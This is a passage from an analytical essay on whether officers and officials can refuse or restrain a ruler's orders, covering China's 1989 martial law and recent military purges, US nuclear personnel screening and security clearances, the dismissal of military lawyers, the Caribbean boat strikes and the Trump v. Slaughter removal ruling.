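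Witnesses claimed that Xu had said such an order should come from the state and not the party, but Xu denied it. Torigian suspects that Xu did mention the legislature but did not question the party's command of the army. Xu had good reason to play down his words in court, and the prosecutors had reason to exaggerate them.

Xu also appealed to a 1980 party document. It allowed members to voice disagreement but required them to carry out decisions, except in extremely urgent situations where doing so would immediately cause serious harm. A massacre seems to fit that exception, but Xu still went to prison.

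Some officers apparently believed a stronger safeguard existed. Yang remarked on May 24 that people in the military thought a valid order needed three signatures, from Deng, Yang and Zhao Ziyang, the party's general secretary. Zhao opposed martial law, so if the rule had been real, he could have stopped the deployment. The troops moved without his signature, whether or not officers had ever followed such a rule.

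### Fourteen armies for one city

Deng did not depend on Xu. *Foreword to ‘The Martial Law Troops of June Fourth’* (Wu, 2017) lists more than 200,000 troops, including units from 14 of China's 24 group armies. Eight of the 14 belonged to the Shenyang, Jinan and Nanjing regions, outside the Beijing Military Region, and an airborne corps came from the commission's direct command. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Losses in Tiananmen Square* suggests that Deng probably wanted to prevent any one army or regional commander from dominating the capital.

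Bringing in so many armies also made a refusal less damaging to Deng, because if one commander said no, 13 other armies remained. The first attempt to enter the city, on May 20, failed because residents blocked the 38th, not because a commander refused.

Soldiers of the 38th were willing to shoot even though they were based only about 90 miles from Beijing and had more ties to the city than soldiers from far away. Commissars did not always get their units to press on. The 28th Group Army stalled west of the square on June 4 when a crowd surrounded it, and both its commander and its commissar lost their posts afterwards.

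### The removals of 2025 and 2026

The Central Military Commission had seven members in late 2022, including Xi. One of them, Defence Minister Li Shangfu, lost his seat within about a year. In October 2025 the party expelled two more, vice chairman He Weidong and Miao Hua, who had run the department in charge of the army's political officers. Those officers were supposed to keep the commanders loyal, and Xi had turned on them as Stalin did in 1937.

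In January 2026 the authorities put two more commission members under investigation, Vice Chairman Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli, the chief of the joint staff. AsiaOne's *China removes 2 top generals from supreme military command body* (2026) reports that both lost their seats on the state's version of the commission on August 28, leaving only Xi and one other active member. The other active member is Zhang Shengmin, a career political officer who leads the army's anti-corruption work. On September 21 the party's Politburo approved expelling both men under investigation from the party and the army, according to China Military's *Zhang Youxia, Liu Zhenli expelled from CPC, military* (2026).

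The official reason is corruption involving "exceptionally large sums of money", according to state media quoted in CNA's *China expels generals accused of graft from Communist Party* (2026). The purge extends well below the commission. *China Ousts 4 More Senior Military Commanders In Widening Purges* (Li, 2026) reports a February estimate by the research group CSIS that more than 100 senior commanders had probably been purged since 2022.

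No public evidence shows that Zhang Youxia or Liu had objected to an order, so their removal doesn't show that Xi was punishing dissent. But they were among the few serving generals with combat experience, and an objection from them to a risky operation would have carried weight. Their successors will know they were removed and may be less willing to object.

Specialists doubt that the purge has made the army reliably obedient. ORCA's *Xi Jinping's Control over the PLA* argues that Xi does not know his senior officers well. They pledge loyalty because he controls promotions and budgets, and in a power struggle they would side with whoever won. Torigian asks whether the army would kill as readily for Xi as for Deng, who had the revolutionary prestige Xi lacks. If they are right, few officers would openly refuse Xi while he looks secure, but many might hesitate if he seemed about to fall.

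### Can a committee restrain its own leader?

Defenders of party committees can reply that the committees prevent one person from deciding alone. Lim argues that healthy disagreement between commander and commissar can catch individual errors, and that Western armies might benefit from a modified version of the system. A brigade's committee could plausibly catch a commander's mistakes, but only a committee at the top could restrain the ruler, because a brigade's committee ranks far below him.

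Such committees have sometimes removed a leader. In October 1964, Nikita Khrushchev's colleagues in the Soviet leadership voted him out, and he retired. They had planned his removal together in secret and had the security service's support.

China's leaders did not stop Deng in 1989, although many disagreed with him. Seven retired generals and two retired marshals called for a peaceful solution. Torigian writes that most of the Politburo Standing Committee, the party's highest body, thought martial law was a terrible idea. But according to the 8964 Museum's summary of the diary of Li Peng, then premier, three of the five members agreed, one was worried and only Zhao was opposed. Li was a leading supporter of martial law, so he may have overstated how many agreed with him.

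Deng was not even a member of that committee. Zhao refused to enforce martial law, yet he accepted Deng's decision as legitimate and said it was "better to have a decision". Torigian attributes this to the party's expectation that power flowed down from a single core leader, so that defying Deng meant defying the party. Khrushchev's colleagues, by contrast, believed that their votes could bind him. In September 2026, Xi had only one colleague left on the military commission, who would have had little chance to test whether votes could bind Xi.

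## When does screening for reliability become screening for loyalty?

Governments also screen people before they reach a post where they could refuse an order. Almost everyone accepts the purpose of many of these checks, since a missile officer who drinks on duty or sells secrets is dangerous whoever is president. But interviewers can use the same checks to reject someone who asks whether an order would be legal, so a ruler who controls the interviews has less need of commissars.

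### The Personnel Reliability Program

The United States screens people who work with nuclear weapons through the Personnel Reliability Program, which dates from the early 1960s. Its governing manual, the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program* (2015), covers missile crews, bomber pilots and submarine commanders, along with many mechanics, armed guards and people who handle launch codes. Cooks and clerks with no access to the weapons are exempt.

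Candidates undergo a background investigation, drug tests, a review of their health and personnel records, and an interview. Investigators repeat the background investigation every five years. Some people in nuclear command and control also face random polygraph tests. The manual requires candidates to be dependable, emotionally stable and loyal to the United States, and to have "a positive attitude toward nuclear weapons duty".

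A *certifying official* decides who qualifies. This is normally the candidate's commander, according to *AF improves its personnel reliability program* (Colón-Francia and Fortner, 2014). The same official can suspend people for up to a year or move to decertify them, which removes them from nuclear duties. A reviewing official must approve each decertification, but also screened and certified the certifying official, so the two are unlikely to judge independently. The manual makes removal mandatory if the certifying official loses confidence in someone's reliability. A removed member of the Air Force can only ask a higher authority to reconsider, according to *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program (PRP) Explained* (ClearanceJobs, 2025).

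Abrams (1991), in *Human Reliability and Safety in the Handling of Nuclear Weapons*, compiled the Pentagon's figures for 1975 to 1990. Officials decertified 5,128 of 119,625 people in 1975 (4.3%) and 1,900 of 66,510 in 1990 (2.9%). The total over the 16 years was about 66,000, for these reasons:

| Reason | Share of removals |
|---|---|
| Drug abuse | 30% |
| Mental, physical or character traits | 20% |
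| Court-martial, serious conviction or contempt for authority | 16% |
| Poor attitude or lack of motivation | 15% |
| Alcohol abuse | 11% |
| Negligence | 8% |

Drugs, alcohol and negligence account for about half of the removals, and they have little to do with politics. More than 10,000 people lost their nuclear duties for "poor attitude", which is harder to interpret because the figures don't distinguish a bored mechanic from an officer with doubts about orders.

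Later removals also include clear cases of misconduct. In 2014 the Air Force temporarily decertified 92 launch officers, almost half of those at one Montana base, over cheating on a monthly exam. About 40 were suspected of cheating, and most of the others had probably known and kept quiet, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *92 Missileers Implicated in Cheating Scandal*.

The programme has also missed dangerous people. In January 1990 Shyam Drizpaul, a technician on a missile submarine, killed three people and then himself. His peers knew that he drank heavily, carried an unauthorised handgun and talked about having no problem killing anyone, but his supervisors never heard about it. *Nuclear Personnel Reliability Program* (1992), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, describes the case and finds that officials had little guidance on how recent or serious misconduct had to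 be to disqualify someone. Vague criteria can let a dangerous person stay and make it easier to remove a harmless person who asks awkward questions.

### Major Hering's question

Harold Hering flew rescue helicopters in Vietnam and expected promotion to lieutenant colonel. In 1973, while training to launch Minuteman missiles, he asked how he could know that a launch order was lawful and came from a sane president. The Air Force removed him from the class. He appealed for two years, lost, left the service and became a long-distance truck driver, as Ron Rosenbaum recounts in Slate's *An Unsung Hero of the Nuclear Age* (2011).

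The Air Force held that a launch officer had no "need to know" the answer. Crews use codes to confirm that an order is genuine, and it was not their job to judge whether the president should have given it. A serious argument for this view is that two officers underground with minutes to act can't investigate the president's reasons or state of mind. Crews known to debate their orders could also weaken deterrence.

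Hering replied that his oath required him to carry out only lawful orders, so he could not keep it without a way to recognise them. He said he needed to know "because I am a human being". He had not objected to nuclear weapons or said that he would refuse a lawful launch. Richard Nixon's defence secretary, James Schlesinger, also worried about the president. He reportedly told commanders to check with him before carrying out any unusual orders from Nixon.

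The Air Force had a stronger case for removing Lieutenant John VanderMolen from the same kind of training in 1970. He morally objected to taking a direct part in using nuclear weapons, although he accepted their value as a deterrent, according to the D.C. Circuit's *John H. Vandermolen, Appellant, v. John C. Stetson* (1977). Someone who won't take part in any launch can't do a launch officer's job, whereas Hering only wanted to know which orders he had a duty to obey.

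In a case before the U.S. Claims Court (1989), a lieutenant colonel had testified that concerns about using nuclear weapons were common among people in missile training. If that is true, removing trainees who voice them teaches the others to keep quiet, and nobody learns in advance what they would do.

The invented figures from the earlier model illustrate how much this could matter. Suppose 20% of trainees would refuse an abusive order, and half of those lose their places for asking Hering's question. Of the remaining officers, 11% would refuse. If five officers must all consent and each decides independently, the chance that they block the order falls from 67% to 45%, even though nobody has deliberately chosen a loyalist.

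### Clearances and the Egan decision

A security clearance is an official decision that someone may have access to secret information. Anyone whose clearance is revoked also loses certification under the nuclear programme. American officials judge clearances by 13 guidelines, most of which concern conduct or circumstances, such as debts, drug use, crimes, foreign ties and careless handling of secrets. One guideline, on allegiance to the United States, is aimed at spying, sabotage and attempts to overthrow the government by force, not ordinary political disagreement.

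Under an order that President Bill Clinton signed in 1995, people who lose a clearance normally receive written reasons, a chance to reply and an appeal to a panel of at least three people. Two members must come from outside the security field, but the agency head appoints the whole panel. The agency head can also withhold any of these steps by certifying that it would reveal secrets and so damage national security.

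In ordinary years, most of this screening looks unpolitical. The Energy Department screens its own nuclear workers. The main issues in the department's 96 clearance appeals in fiscal 2017 were honesty, criminal conduct, mental health, alcohol and drugs, ClearanceJobs reported. *Personnel Security Assurance Program*, which reviewed one of the department's programmes over the years 1992 to 2000, found that generally fewer than 5% of removals each year involved doubts about someone's loyalty, trustworthiness or reliability. Most of the others were administrative, such as retirements.

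When a decision does look political, courts can do little about it. Thomas Egan was a labourer at a naval facility that serviced Trident missile submarines. The Navy denied him a clearance because of his criminal record and past drinking, then dismissed him because the job required one. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court ruled that the board hearing federal employees' appeals could not review the reasons for the denial. It held that nobody has a right to a clearance, and that predicting who might betray secrets is the executive branch's job. The board could still check whether the Navy had followed the required procedures.

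Judges still disagree about how far *Egan* reaches. Later in 1988, the Supreme Court allowed constitutional claims by a man whom the CIA had dismissed after he disclosed that he was gay. In April 2026 a federal appeals court ruled against a former Homeland Security employee who said his clearance had stalled in retaliation for complaints of disability discrimination. But the court called *Egan* a "nonjurisdictional limit", according to Bloomberg Law's *Former DHS Worker's Appeal of Security Clearance Review Denied* (2026). That means courts have the power to hear such cases, even if *Egan* usually stops them from second-guessing the clearance decision.

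### Loyalty boards, gay employees and Oppenheimer

The United States has screened openly for political beliefs before. In March 1947, as fear of Soviet spies grew, President Harry Truman set up boards to look for disloyalty throughout the federal civil service. They could count membership of a listed organisation, or even sympathy with one, against an employee. Some Soviet spies had worked for the government, but the boards also examined people with no access to secrets.

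Dorothy Bailey, who trained staff at a federal employment agency, lost her job on the word of informants whose names neither she nor the board knew. During the proceedings, an official asked her whether she had written to the Red Cross about separating donated blood by race. An appeals court upheld the dismissal, and its ruling stood when the Supreme Court split 4–4 in 1951.

President Dwight Eisenhower replaced Truman's programme in April 1953 with a broader test, under which agencies had to decide whether employing someone was clearly consistent with national security. His order listed "sexual perversion" as a ground for doubt, and agencies used it to dismiss thousands of gay men and lesbians. Officials argued that foreign agents could blackmail them. But a Senate inquiry in 1950 had relied on one example, an Austrian officer from before the First World War, and the threat of dismissal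 itself added to a blackmailer's leverage. The civil service dropped its general ban in 1975. Clinton's 1995 order barred officials from denying a clearance solely because of sexual orientation, and the nuclear programme's manual now forbids using it as a factor.

The physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the first atomic bomb, lost his security clearance in 1954. Lewis Strauss, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission and was hostile to him, chose the three-member board that heard the case. The board found Oppenheimer loyal but voted 2–1 against him, partly because of his lack of enthusiasm for the hydrogen bomb. The commission then ruled against him 4–1, citing defects of character and his communist associates but not his views on the hydrogen bomb. Oppenheimer had lied to security officers during the war, so the case was not only about his opinions.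 In December 2022, Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm voided the decision because the commission had used an unfair process and broken its own rules.

The Soviet Union selected more openly for background. Abrams reports that it reserved demanding posts, such as those in the missile forces, for intelligent recruits with "sound" political histories. Ethnic Russians filled most of the sensitive nuclear posts, although they made up barely half the population.

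### Revocations by presidential order

When Trump returned to office in January 2025, he revoked the clearances of about 50 former officials. Nearly all had signed a 2020 letter suggesting that Russia might be behind the release of emails from the laptop of Joe Biden's son Hunter. In March he ordered agencies to revoke the clearances of a list of people that included Joe Biden, Kamala Harris, Hillary Clinton and New York's attorney general, Letitia James, according to the ACLU of D.C.'s *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President* (2026). The stated reason was that their access to secrets no longer served the national interest.

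The list also included Mark Zaid, a lawyer who represents government whistleblowers and had held a clearance for more than two decades. In 2019 he represented the intelligence employee who had complained about Trump's dealings with Ukraine's president, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025). On December 23, 2025, Judge Amir Ali of that court blocked the revocation of Zaid's clearance and called it "retribution" for his choice of clients, according to Bloomberg Government's *Judge Reinstates Whistleblower Lawyer Zaid's Clearance* (2025). The order protected only Zaid. PBS News' *Judge blocks Trump effort to strip security clearance from attorney* (2025) reports that Trump's memorandum had targeted 14 other people.

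The administration appealed, arguing that the Constitution leaves access to secrets to the executive branch and that judges may not second-guess its choices (Washington Examiner, *Judge overstepped by ordering Mark Zaid's security clearance restored*, 2026). At the hearing on May 14, 2026, its lawyer said that courts could not review a revocation even if the president's reason was someone's race, religion or refusal to pay a $1 million bribe (Foretek, *DOJ Asserts Broad Power In BigLaw Executive Order Appeal*, 2026). The lawyer was describing the limits of the courts' power, but if the argument succeeds, a president could revoke an approver's clearance for any reason. The appeals court had not ruled as of June, when the Knight Institute's *Amicus Brief* (2026) last recorded the case's status.

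In August the Pentagon revoked the clearance of Frank Kendall, Biden's air force secretary, who had signed the nuclear programme's manual in 2015 as a Pentagon under secretary. It accused him of giving a news organisation secret information about Air Force One, according to CBS News' *Pentagon revokes security clearance of former Air Force chief* (2026). A month earlier, The New York Times had quoted Kendall as surprised that Trump had flown abroad in a converted jet from Qatar. Kendall said nobody had told him what he was supposed to have revealed, according to Albert L's *Former Air Force Secretary To Sue Over Clearance Revocation* (2026). He hired Zaid and said he would sue. Leaking secrets is a good reason to revoke a clearance, but without details, outsiders can't tell whether Kendall did it.

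### Polygraphs, secrecy agreements and hiring questions

The nuclear programme's polygraph tests are meant to find spies. In July 2025, The New York Times reported that the FBI had used polygraphs to ask some senior employees whether they had said anything negative about its director, Kash Patel. An agency can therefore use the same test to check personal loyalty. Polygraphs aren't very good for either purpose. The National Research Council, a scientific advisory body, concluded in 2003 that they were too inaccurate for screening employees.

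In October 2025, The Washington Post described a draft Pentagon plan for random polygraphs and strict non-disclosure agreements covering more than 5,000 people at its headquarters. The Pentagon's spokesman called the report untrue. Reuters reported the same month that the department had asked officials working on operations in Latin America to sign non-disclosure agreements. Such agreements can protect a mission, but they may also make an officer with legal doubts afraid to consult anyone outside the operation, even though the law protects some disclosures to Congress and inspectors general.

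Some hiring questions have been more openly political. The Washington Post reported in February 2025 that interviewers had asked two candidates for intelligence posts whether the 2020 election was "stolen". Neither gave the desired answer, and both were rejected, though there may have been other reasons for that. In May 2025 the government's personnel office announced essay questions for most applicants to career civil service jobs. One asked how they would help advance the president's executive orders and policy priorities. The office presented the plan as a return to hiring on merit, and it later told agencies that applicants could leave the essays blank. Unions sued that November, arguing that the question was an illegal loyalty test.

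A president can reasonably want political appointees who share his aims, but people in career posts are supposed to serve presidents of either party. An applicant who thinks some of the president's orders are illegal has no safe way to answer that essay question honestly.

### Four questions about a screening rule

Four questions help distinguish a check on reliability from a check on loyalty to the ruler. Is the criterion conduct or opinion? Who decides? Can an outsider review the decision? Does it count against candidates if they ask about legality?

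| Case | Conduct or opinion? | Who decides? | Outside review? | Does asking about legality count against the candidate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personnel Reliability Program | Mostly conduct, but also "attitude" | Commander and a second officer | Very little | It can, through "loss of confidence" |
| Hering | A question he asked | Air Force | None that helped him | Yes |
| Ordinary clearances | Mostly conduct | The agency | Courts rarely examine the reasons | Not under the guidelines |
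| Truman's loyalty boards | Opinions and associations | Government boards | Yes, but courts upheld Bailey's dismissal | It could, if it sounded like dissent |
| Dismissal of gay employees | Private life | The agency | Little at first | Not the issue |
| Oppenheimer | Both | A commission and a board its chairman chose | None that helped him | Not the issue, but policy advice did |
| Zaid | Whom he represented | The president | A judge blocked it, and the government appealed | Yes, in effect, because his clients reported suspected abuses |
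| Kendall | Alleged conduct | The Pentagon | He said he would sue | Unknown |
| Civil service essay | Opinion | The hiring agency | Unions sued | Probably, if the doubt concerns the president's orders |

No single answer settles a case. A rule about conduct protects little if nobody outside can see the evidence, as Kendall's case shows. Outside review also protects little if the reviewers accept a bad criterion, as they did in Bailey's case. Some opinions matter for the job, as VanderMolen's did.

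An officer who approves drone strikes can't refuse an unlawful order without first asking whether it is lawful, so a programme that penalises asking removes the people most likely to restrain the ruler. Drug tests and background checks don't have that effect. A government could keep them for approvers and either drop the "positive attitude" requirement or define it as willingness to carry out lawful duties.

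### Clearing the members of a secret panel

Suppose Congress created a five-member panel to approve drone strikes on secret targets and reserved two seats for people the opposition nominates. Members would need clearances to see the intelligence, and the officials who grant clearances work for the president. Those officials could reject the opposition's first nominee over old debts and the second for reasons too secret to explain. The opposition might then nominate someone mild enough to get through. The president's side would have influenced all five seats without breaking the nomination rule. Officials could also revoke the clearance of a member who had just refused a strike, leaving that person on the panel but unable to read its files.

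The effect of an empty seat depends on the voting rule. If every member present must consent, each vacancy removes a veto. If the panel can't approve anything until it has all five members, a president who wants strikes has a reason to clear nominees quickly, but the opposition could block every strike by not nominating anyone.

Members of Congress and federal judges don't need clearances, because their office entitles them to handle secrets. A panel of judges or legislators would therefore be harder to influence through clearances, although their staff, who would do much of the reading, usually do need them. Officials would also still decide which documents the panel had a "need to know", the rule the Air Force applied to Hering.

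## What happens to approvers who can be dismissed or overruled?

A ruler who screens candidates has to guess how they will behave in the job. The power to dismiss approvers reduces the need to guess, because the ruler can replace anyone who refuses.

In the earlier example, five independent officers must all consent to a strike, and each has an invented 20% chance of refusing an abusive order. A neutral board picks them, so the ruler appoints nobody. If the ruler cannot dismiss them, they block the order 67% of the time. If the ruler can dismiss anyone who refuses and ask the board for a replacement, up to twice per seat, the order fails only if three people in a row refuse in the same seat. The chance of a block then falls to 4%, and the ruler would have to dismiss only about one person on average.

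The real figure might be even lower, because someone who replaces a colleague dismissed for refusing has a reason to approve. But finding a replacement takes time, and the truck may drive away first. So dismissal helps a ruler most in a long campaign, when the same approvers face similar orders week after week.

### The lawyers Hegseth called "roadblocks"

In February 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth fired Lieutenant General Joseph Berger, the US Army's top lawyer, and Lieutenant General Charles Plummer, who held the same post in the Air Force. Defense One's *Pentagon would have to explain future JAG firings under NDAA provision* also lists the Navy's top lawyer among those fired. According to Military Times, the stated reason was that Berger and Plummer were not "well-suited" to provide recommendations when lawful orders were given. Three days after the firings, Hegseth called the lawyers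 "roadblocks to orders that are given by a commander in chief".

The judge advocate general is each service's top lawyer and the main legal adviser to its leaders. Defense One's *Hegseth orders ‘ruthless’ review of JAGs* explains that a board of officers must recommend candidates before the president nominates one and the Senate votes. The law also forbids the Defense Department from interfering with the lawyers' independent advice. These rules make it hard to install a loyalist, but they did not keep Berger or Plummer in office.

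Hegseth had long argued that overcautious lawyers put American soldiers in danger, and a defence secretary can reasonably want advisers he trusts. But none of the lawyers he fired could block an order, so he could have ignored their advice without firing them. The firings may have had more effect on the lawyers who worked under them. The Air Force and Navy alone had more than 2,200 uniformed lawyers in late 2025, and all of them could see what happened to their superiors. Nobody has measured whether their advice changed.

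### The boat strikes

On September 2, 2025, US forces attacked a boat in the Caribbean that the administration said was smuggling drugs, then killed the survivors in a follow-up strike. By late December the campaign had killed at least 105 people. It was still going on 14 months after it began (Ceder, 2026, *US kills 6 in alleged drug boat strike as legal concerns persist*). People order these strikes, so they are not a case of autonomous weapons, but they show what can happen when a lawyer objects to a campaign the president wants.

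In July the administration had asked the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which interprets the law for the executive branch, for an opinion. In August the senior lawyer at Southern Command, the Miami headquarters responsible for the region, reportedly objected. According to The Independent's *Top military lawyer raised concerns about Trump’s ‘drug boat’ strikes*, the lawyer warned that the strikes could amount to extrajudicial killings and put service members in legal trouble. Common Dreams identifies him as Paul Meagher, a Marine colonel. Both accounts rely on the same NBC News report, which cited unnamed sources.

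The Justice Department's opinion prevailed. The Intercept (2025) reports that it argued the drugs are lawful military targets because they earn money for cartels with which the administration says the United States is in an armed conflict. The opinion also addressed one of the worries attributed to Meagher by finding that troops who took part would not face prosecution, according to the Washington Examiner's *DOJ memo says US troops safe from prosecution over smuggling boat strikes*.

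Military lawyers had little room to disagree once the opinion existed. Three days before the February firings, President Donald Trump had signed an executive order making his and the attorney general's interpretations of the law binding on executive branch employees. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law argues that this order required military lawyers to follow the opinion even if they thought the strikes unlawful.

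Chief Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell denied that any Pentagon lawyer with knowledge of the strikes had raised concerns about their legality, according to The Daily Beast. An unnamed official told The Washington Post that no one had dissented among Pentagon lawyers or on an eight-member interagency legal panel. But the same Post story, according to Just Security, reported that government lawyers who raised concerns were later removed from their posts. Parnell's denial and the report about Meagher could both be true if Parnell was not counting Meagher, a colonel in Miami, as a Pentagon lawyer.

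Brian Finucane, a former government lawyer, told The Intercept that the White House may have obtained the opinion as a "permission slip" to overcome resistance from officers. A more ordinary explanation is that the services' top lawyers expect little say over high-level policy, such as whether a group counts as a terrorist target, as a retired senior Air Force lawyer told Air & Space Forces Magazine for *Drug Boat Strikes Spark Debate Over Legal Justification*. If so, keeping Berger and Plummer might not have changed the opinion.

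### Why advice is not a veto

Admiral Frank Bradley, who commanded the September 2 operation, sought legal advice and then made his own decision, as commanders normally do. Daniel Maurer, a former military lawyer, explains in AlterNet's *Ex-JAG officer reveals how Trump's Pentagon officials breached 'red line'* that a lawyer usually sits in the operations centre with the commander, weapons experts and planners, but that the commander decides whatever the lawyer advises. Advice can still change a commander's mind, and a commander who ignores a written warning can't easily claim later to have thought the strike was legal.

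To turn advice into a veto, a rule would have to bar any strike without the signature of the command's senior lawyer. Under such a rule, Meagher's reported objection would have stopped the first boat strike only if his superiors had no way around it. They might have asked a more agreeable lawyer to sign, treated the Justice Department's opinion as a substitute, or transferred Meagher and asked his replacement. Unless the rule prohibited all of these, the signature would soon become a formality.

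A lawyer's veto would let a colonel overrule an admiral, and lawyers can be wrong. If the Justice Department read the law correctly, a veto would have let Meagher stop a lawful campaign. The government also needs some way to settle legal disputes, since it can't fight under one interpretation of the law in Miami and another in Hawaii. But the head of the Office of Legal Counsel, who settles them, is also a presidential appointee and can be dismissed by the president who wants the strike.

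A reasonable compromise might be a weaker rule, under which a lawyer's refusal would delay a planned strike until a named senior official overrode it in writing and sent the reasons to Congress. That delay would be enough to make the lawyer an approver. The rule could exempt missile defence and other cases where waiting would lead to deaths, if it defined them narrowly.

### The 2026 review and the early departures

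On March 11, 2026, during the war with Iran, Hegseth ordered a "ruthless, no-excuses review" of the department's legal offices. His memo suggested that civilian lawyers under each service's general counsel take over work such as contracts, property and patents. Uniformed lawyers would keep military justice and operations, so on paper they would still advise commanders about strikes. The offices had 45 days to report where their duties overlapped and about six months to make the changes.

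Hegseth said the review would free military lawyers to advise commanders in the field. Aaron Brynildson, a law professor and former military lawyer, told Defense One that some civilian lawyers were better suited to work that uniformed ones were doing. But an unnamed insider thought the review was really meant to reduce accountability by moving decisions to the general counsels, who are political appointees. The planned split of duties doesn't support that reading very well, though dividing "operational" from other law leaves room to argue about who handles a disputed strike.

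Senior officers continued to leave. By the summer of 2026, at least 20 generals, admirals and civilian leaders had departed under Hegseth, by the count in CBS News' *Here are the military and civilian leaders who've been fired, forced out*. These are some of the best-known cases:

| Officer | Post | How the officer left | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berger and Plummer | Top lawyers of the Army and Air Force | Fired, February 2025 | Not "well-suited" to advise on lawful orders |
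| Rear Admiral Milton Sands | Head of Naval Special Warfare Command | Fired, August 2025 | Disputed |
| Admiral Alvin Holsey | Head of Southern Command | Retired two years early, late 2025 | None when he announced it |
| General Randy George | Army chief of staff | Left about 18 months early, April 2026 | Little public explanation |
| Brigadier General Eric Widmar | Legal counsel to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs | Announced early retirement, 2026 | Family |
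| Lieutenant General Brett Sylvia | Chief planner for the Joint Chiefs | Removed, October 2026 | Accounts differ |

Several officials suggested to The Intercept that Hegseth fired Sands for raising concerns about attacks on civilian boats. The Pentagon denied this. Just Security describes reports that Holsey stepped down after questioning the strikes' legality. The strikes began while Holsey was in command and continued after he left, so any objection he made did not stop them.

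Widmar told ProPublica's Rutledge that his job had kept him apart from his wife for two years and that he wanted to put his family first. No public evidence contradicts that account. A source told ABC News that Sylvia's superiors had lost confidence in him (Cook, 2026, *Hegseth fires top military planner*). A defence official told Slayton and Nieberg that Sylvia was under investigation for giving information to the press (2026, *Top military planner on Joint Chiefs of Staff latest general to be fired*).

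Some of these departures may not have been punishment for dissent. Some of the retirements may also have been involuntary, since officers sometimes retire because they expect to be fired, and outsiders usually can't tell. Most of these officers did not approve strikes. Widmar gave legal advice, Sylvia made plans, and an Army chief of staff trains and equips soldiers but does not command them in battle.

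The departures could still influence approvers elsewhere. Kori Schake of the American Enterprise Institute, a research organisation, told Rutledge that unexplained removals make people hesitant to take initiative. *When Military Leaders Fear Speaking Up, Everyone Is at Risk* (Baumgartner, Chamberlin and colleagues, 2026) argues that officers must be able to challenge questionable orders without fear of retaliation. When the government gives no clear reason for a removal, other officers can't tell what might get them removed too, and may decide that agreeing is safest.

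### The case for free removal

Voters can dismiss a president but not a general, so the president needs control over the generals. In April 1951, President Harry Truman fired General Douglas MacArthur, who wanted to extend the Korean War to China and had publicly challenged Truman's policy of keeping it limited. MacArthur was more popular than Truman at the time. If Truman had been unable to remove him, an unelected general might have brought the country into a much larger war.

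Commanders who are protected from dismissal can put pressure on an elected government, as happened in Chile. General Augusto Pinochet gave up the presidency in 1990 but remained head of the army until 1998, under a constitution that prevented his elected successors from dismissing him on their own authority. In May 1993, while officials were investigating payments to his son, soldiers in combat dress gathered near the presidential palace. A 2005 reform restored the president's power to dismiss commanders.

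One reply is that Pinochet was dangerous because he commanded an army, and an approver who can only refuse has no troops to seize power with. Protecting the power to refuse is safer than protecting a command, especially if the approver serves one short term and a superior can remove him or her for misconduct or incompetence after a hearing. But a wrongful refusal to intercept a missile could lead to more deaths than most mutinies, and a hearing the following month would come too late to prevent them.

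Free removal also makes it clear who is responsible. In 2026 the US Supreme Court said that when a government uses power badly, the people should know whom to blame and "whom to fire". This works less well for secret strikes, because voters can't blame a president for a strike they never hear about. Secrecy can also hide that an officer lost a post for refusing a strike.

### What Trump v. Slaughter leaves

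The strongest legal protection for an official is a rule that the president may dismiss that person only for cause, such as neglect or misconduct. In *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), the Supreme Court upheld such a rule for the Federal Trade Commission, which regulates business, because it thought the commission exercised no executive power. President Franklin Roosevelt had fired a conservative commissioner, William Humphrey, without naming a cause. After the ruling, Congress created many agencies with similar protections.

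In March 2025, Trump fired the Federal Trade Commission's two Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, telling them their service did not fit his administration's priorities. He also dismissed other officials, including Democratic members of the board that oversees privacy in counterterrorism. Slaughter sued. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 for Trump and overruled what remained of *Humphrey's Executor*.

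Chief Justice John Roberts wrote in the Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) that subordinates who exercise the president's power must be removable by the president. He added that officials protected from removal tend to become more dependent on Congress, so they don't escape politics. The dissenters, led by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, replied that the Constitution has no provision on removing such officials and that the ruling upset more than a century of practice. Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the majority but warned that presidents would now control broad powers that Congress might never have given to agencies if it had expected presidents to control them.

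Deciding whether to fire a missile is almost certainly an executive power. The president could therefore probably dismiss the opposition's two nominees to the five-member panel imagined earlier as soon as they refused a strike. A law protecting them from dismissal would be unlikely to survive in court.

The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that the ruling did not settle how far Congress may protect against the removal of "inferior officers", who work under someone other than the president. The Court had twice allowed limits on removing some of them when the head of a department made the appointment, including in an 1886 case about a naval cadet. A civilian reviewer appointed by the defence secretary would fit these precedents better than a colonel, whom the president appoints with the Senate's consent, but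 courts might now strike down removal protections for either.

Congress has also long limited the president's power to dismiss officers from the military. In peacetime, dismissal generally requires a court-martial. This gives an approver's livelihood some protection, but it doesn't protect their veto, because the president can keep them in the military and give their post to someone else.

On the same day as *Slaughter*, the Court treated the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, differently because of its distinct history. It upheld the governors' protection against dismissal and found that the administration had not given one of them, Lisa Cook, a chance to argue her case before Trump fired her, according to *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (Bomboy, 2026). A similar right to a hearing would give an approver time and make the government state its reasons.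 The Court probably would not extend the exception to people who approve strikes, since no comparable tradition exists for them.

### Notice, reassignment and acting appointments

Congress has other tools that interfere less with the president's removal power. The compromise text of the defence act for fiscal 2026 requires the defence secretary to notify Congress within five days of removing a service's top lawyer, and to give a reason. A former military lawyer told Defense One that the Pentagon would probably give a generic reason, such as a loss of confidence. The rule would not have covered Meagher or Widmar, because neither was a service's top lawyer.

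According to the Congressional Research Service, the Senate committee's fiscal 2027 draft includes a wider notice rule for generals and admirals that would also require a fuller explanation within 30 days. The House committee proposed a similar rule. Both rules cover early departures, so pressing an officer to retire would not avoid the notice requirement. But the notice would still come only after the approver had gone.

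Advance notice of a dismissal would give Congress and the approver time to respond, if courts enforced it. The law requires presidents to give Congress 30 days' notice before removing inspectors general, the officials who investigate waste and abuse inside agencies. Trump fired about 17 of them in January 2025 without giving that notice. In September, a judge ruled that the firings had broken the law but did not reinstate the officials who sued, reasoning that Trump could give the notice and then fire them again.

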